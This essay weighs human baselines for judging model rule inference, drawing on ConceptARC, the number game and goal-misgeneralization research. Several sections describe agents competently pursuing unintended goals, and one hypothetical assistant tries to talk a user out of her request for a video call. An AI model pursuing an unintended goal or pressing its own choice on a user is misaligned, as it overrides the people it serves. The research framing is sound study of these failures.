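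In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% in which the rule was inconsistent or the examples left it ambiguous. They then tested eight open reasoning models, without asking them to state the rules in words.

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, so it probably found a reliable rule for some of them. In 70% of the puzzles, it got some grids right and others wrong. It may have had a rule that worked only some of the time, or the right rule but trouble applying it, and it's impossible to tell which from the grids alone.

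Mondorf and colleagues didn't test people, so there is no human baseline for solving all ten grids. People make careless mistakes too, and some who understood a rule perfectly would probably get at least one grid wrong.

A smaller experiment suggests that too few examples can be part of the problem. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on only the examples in these puzzles. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. The second result was higher than that of any reasoning model given three examples.

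## When choosing an unintended rule counts as a failure

A solver that misses a rule after three examples and finds it after 24 may only have lacked information. The same could be true of the model that rejects 24 in the number game because it took 16, 8, 2 and 64 to be powers of two, when the programmer meant even numbers. One way to decide whether such a model has failed is an argument from the human baseline:

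1. The examples fit both the intended rule and the rule the learner chose.
2. A learner fails only if something available to it favoured the intended rule.
3. What people choose when they see the same material shows what that material favoured.
4. So if people are divided, or choose as the model did, the model hasn't failed.

By this argument, the model's rejection of 24 is not a failure, because Tenenbaum's participants overwhelmingly followed the same rule. But each step of the argument can be challenged.

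### Mistakes that people share

The argument covers only rules that fit all the examples, and many human-like errors come from rules that don't. In the ARC puzzle about the least common shape, the most common wrong answer is to colour the rightmost shape red, which contradicts the third example. Anyone who gives that answer has made a mistake, even if many other people make it too.

Some errors that people and models share involve no ambiguity. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models another of Wason's puzzles. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you need to turn over the D and the 7, because only a D without a 3 can break it. People usually pick the D, but they pick the 3 far more often than the 7. In earlier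 research, even academic mathematicians got an abstract version right less than half the time. The participants in the 2022 study did no better than chance overall. The models generally did better than chance, but the task was still hard for them. Like people, they tended to do better when the rule was realistic, such as a minimum drinking age.

People and models also judged arguments partly by how believable the conclusion was. For example, people often accept that if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, then some students write essays. They accept the argument much less often when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although neither conclusion follows. The arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. This similarity may help explain an error, but it doesn't make the answer correct.

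A rule that contradicts an example can still be a reasonable choice. A user who pastes in fifty hand-labelled emails has probably mislabelled a few, so a short rule that fits all but one can be a better guess than a long rule that fits them all. Goodman and colleagues' model allows for mislabelled examples. But someone solving an ARC puzzle has no such reason to ignore an example.

### What the designer wanted

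Researchers who study goal misgeneralization count pursuing an unintended goal as a failure even if nothing favoured the intended one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply the term when a system in a new setting still has the abilities it needs for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. The feedback it received in training may have been entirely correct.

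Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition for agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average over the paths τ that it takes,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side of the inequality is the probability of the agent's path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The right side is the path's probability if the agent is following a fixed pattern of behaviour that needn't serve any goal. Comparing the two distinguishes agents that competently pursue the wrong goal from agents that have stopped working.

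Neither definition depends on whether the agent could have inferred the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines. If its designers had wanted yellow things, the same behaviour would have been a success. Nothing in the training favoured either goal, so under the argument from the human baseline, neither choice would be a failure.

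In other experiments, the training rewards did favour the intended goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent earned rewards for apples but never for shields, which it could pick up for protection. Each training game lasted only 25 steps, so monsters were almost always around. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples.

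Another agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than one moving at random, although it could observe its penalties. Both agents failed even when judged only on the information available to them.

A defender of the human baseline can reply that the definitions concern whether a system does what its designers wanted, while the argument concerns whether the learner drew a bad conclusion. Shah and colleagues themselves trace goal misgeneralization to feedback that fits several goals rather than to wrong feedback.

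Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, gives a similar example about people. In the video game *Fallout 4*, building a copper statue earned players a few experience points, so some spent twelve hours building and dismantling tens of thousands of statues. The game was badly designed, and the remedy is to change its rewards. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood what they were doing.

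Better training often helps machines in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on game levels that always had a coin at the far end, and it learned to run to the end whether or not the coin was there. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

But the training isn't always at fault, because an agent can rely on a rule that its training contradicted. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent learned to head for the top right corner. It still tended to do so when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around that corner during training, until the region became quite large.

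Researchers have to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, which can be as ambiguous as any set of examples. The agent that ran past the coin might have been heading right or heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that "move right" was the better description.

### A needless question

Shah and colleagues also found a case that involved no training by reward, in Gopher, a 2021 language model with 280 billion weights. They gave it a prompt containing ten worked dialogues. In each one, a user asked for the value of an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3, and the computer asked for the values of the two unknowns before giving the answer.

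Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when a new expression had one or three unknowns. When the expression was 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and it answered 8 after being told that 6 was 6. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

Both "ask at least one question" and "ask only about unknowns" fit all ten dialogues, so the dialogues alone are ambiguous. But the prompt opened with a description of a computer that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and gives the result once it has all their values. Despite this description, Gopher still produced questions when there were no unknowns, so it failed by the argument's standard.

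Shah and colleagues report no human answers. Most people would probably say 8 straight away, although a participant who treated the ten dialogues as a script might ask the question too. Even if many did, that would only show how strongly the dialogues suggest asking, and asking would still go against the instruction.

### What human answers are evidence of

People's choices also depend on the people and on how researchers tested them, which weakens the argument's assumption that those choices show what the material favoured. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) points out that an algorithm doesn't tire over many trials, and that people can't set aside what they already know. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone gives the example of a scoring system that rates machines as more "brain-like" the more closely they match human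 responses. A small child has a human brain but would almost certainly score badly on it.

Differences in preparation can also determine whether people or models do better. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen then added a few examples to the models' prompts to make up for the missing preparation. The models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Giving people and models the same material therefore has to include whatever prepared people for the task.

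Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test of that ability, when something else may have caused the failure.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: give machines human limitations, give people the machines' limitations, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone took the second approach. Image-recognition networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels had confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These answers looked absurd, but when people had to choose from some of the same labels for the same pictures, their answers moved closer to the networks' and matched them more often than chance would predict.

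The format also matters for the ConceptARC puzzle in which Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the shapes by size and broke ties using the digits that represented their colours. Beger and colleagues quote one participant's much shorter rule: "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only."

The designers of ARC assume that a simple combination of basic ideas, such as objects and numbers, describes a puzzle better than a complicated one that fits equally well. A solver who shares that assumption has a reason to prefer the shorter rule to Gemini's. The human answers are little help in choosing between the two rules, because people saw only colours and nobody has tested them on the digits.

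### What people already know

People also use knowledge that isn't in the examples. In an imaginary case from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights by watching two of Alice's choices. The costs below are in arbitrary units.

| Choice | Flight Alice took | Flights she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| First | Cost 7, nonstop, at night | Cost 4, one stop, at night; cost 8, one stop, by day |
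| Second | Cost 8, nonstop, at night | Cost 5, one stop, at night; cost 7, one stop, by day |

Alice strongly prefers nonstop flights, and she also likes them to be cheap and during the day. But her choices fit just as well if she enjoys expensive night flights. The assistant happens to settle on the second explanation, and next time it books the worst available flight for her.

A human assistant would be unlikely to make that mistake, because people know that travellers like to save money. The human's answer would reflect that knowledge rather than what Alice's two choices favoured. Whether an assistant should have known this too depends on what kind of assistant it is. The one in the example has only three adjustable numbers, for cost, stops and night flights. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about travel, so if it drew the same conclusion, it would be failing to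 use information available to it.

Image-recognition networks can learn the human preference for shape, though other human preferences may be out of a machine's reach. Firestone discusses pictures that combine the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call them cats, but many networks classify them as elephants. Shape and skin texture nearly always go together in ordinary photographs, so a network can learn from either. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which only shape was a reliable guide, the networks switched to shape. They had been capable of using it before, but their earlier training rarely required it.

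To argue from the human baseline, one has to know what people relied on and whether the model had it, as well as what people chose.

Such comparisons can be biased against machines in other ways. Buckner calls measuring machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability *anthropofabulation*. Human baselines protect well against this because they come from testing actual people. They help less against what Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a strategy unlike the human one can't reflect real ability. For example, a model might add numbers correctly by a method no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf would judge the method by whether it works generally, treating human abilities as a starting point for the investigation rather than a requirement.

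Gemini's rule also does badly on that test. It removes the right objects only when the top and bottom objects come first in the size ranking, and it produced the wrong grid.

### When people and the ideal learner disagree

After the examples 66 and 78, Tenenbaum's Bayesian model gives "multiples of six" a higher probability than "even numbers", but *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* found that many people lean towards "even numbers". Both rules fit the examples. If human answers are the standard for which rule the examples favour, a language model that chooses "multiples of six" has chosen badly.

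The size principle favors "multiples of six" unless "even numbers" was roughly ten times as plausible to begin with. People who choose "even numbers" may have good reason to find it that plausible, or they may have missed the other rule.

The right standard depends partly on where the rule came from. If a computer picked both the rule and the examples at random, an ideal learner with a realistic prior is the better standard, because it will be right more often than people. If a person picked 66 and 78 to illustrate a rule, how other people interpret those numbers is evidence of what that person meant, even if their arithmetic is poor. People write most of the prompts that language models receive, so a model that interprets examples as people do may often serve its users better than one that interprets them as the ideal learner would.

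That is a limited reason to consult human answers, because interpreting examples is a different task from choosing them. Someone with even numbers in mind might well have picked a more varied pair.

The ideal learner isn't a neutral judge either, since its answer depends on its list of rules and its prior.

The table gives a verdict for each combination of fit and human agreement.

| The learner's choice | People often make it | People seldom make it |
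|---|---|---|
| Fits the examples and instructions | No bad inference ("powers of two" after 16, 8, 2 and 64) | Depends on why people choose differently ("multiples of six" after 66 and 78) |
| Contradicts an example or instruction | A mistake that people share (colouring the rightmost shape red) | A mistake |

A choice in the bottom row is a mistake even if people make it too, unless the examples may contain errors. Gopher's question is in that row, so no human data is needed to call the choice a mistake. Gemini's rule is in the top row, where the lack of a fair human baseline matters.

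### Harm without a bad inference

A model can make a reasonable inference and still do damage. One model chose where to put a customer's cloud storage based on the customer's name. The two examples it had seen allowed that interpretation, but the customer's data would have ended up in the wrong part of the world.

This problem is worse when one model serves many users. Suppose 60% of people would interpret a prompt one way and 40% the other, and the users who write such prompts are split the same way. If a different human assistant helped each user, the errors would be spread across both groups. A model that always chose the majority interpretation would be wrong for every user in the minority. Yet by the argument from the human baseline, none of these errors would count as failures, because people are divided about the prompt.

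Shah and colleagues also note that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks down. The agent with the bad guide is a small example, since it would have done better by standing still.

### Asking instead of guessing

A learner that can't tell which rule is right could say so or ask, but most of the tests that compare people with models don't allow this. The answer must be yes or no in Bigelow and Piantadosi's version of the number game, a finished grid in ARC, and X or Y in AmbiBench, the sentence-labelling test by Tamkin and colleagues. Some of the older models tested on AmbiBench often replied with something else, such as Z, and lost marks. When the instruction withheld the relevant feature and there were only two examples, "can't tell" would have been the most accurate answer, but it would have earned no marks.

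Buckner points out the same problem in image recognition. People can normally dismiss a picture as odd or ambiguous, but the networks had to label it.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could keep track of all the rules that fit its training and defer to a person whenever those rules disagree. They warn that the system may be far too cautious if it acts only when every rule agrees, and that if it weighs the rules instead, its decisions depend heavily on the prior.

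The first difficulty is serious in the number game. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the rules left on Tenenbaum's list are "powers of two", "even numbers" and 74 intervals. All of them include 4 and 32, but they differ on the other 94 numbers that haven't appeared, so the learner would have to ask about each of those. A learner that considered every possible set of numbers would have to ask about all 96 unseen numbers.

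Weighing the rules makes asking more practical. A learner should ask when

chance of being wrong × cost of an error > cost of asking

Suppose the learner considers only "even numbers" and "powers of two", and starts out 10 to 1 in favour of "even numbers". If it assumes strong sampling, the probability that 24 fits the rule is only 0.4% after the four examples, so it should reject 24 without asking unless an error would be more than about 260 times as bad as asking a question. If it assumes weak sampling, the probability is 91%, so it should accept 24, but ask first if an error would be more than 11 times as bad as asking.

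This calculation includes harm as well as evidence. Asking where to put a customer's data takes a few seconds, and moving it later could easily take hundreds of times as long. Asking could therefore be the right choice even when nearly everyone would interpret the examples the same way.

The answer to the question also has to distinguish between the rules. Asking whether 24 belongs would decide between "even numbers" and "powers of two", but asking what 6 is would not help a computer choose between them.

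Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "book whatever Alice prefers" both fit that history. Once the pandemic starts, they want the assistant to ask whether she would rather meet in person or online. They worry that it will instead suggest a restaurant and, when she asks for a video call, try to talk her out of it. Her request no longer fits "book a restaurant", so the assistant is making a mistake regardless of what other people would have done.
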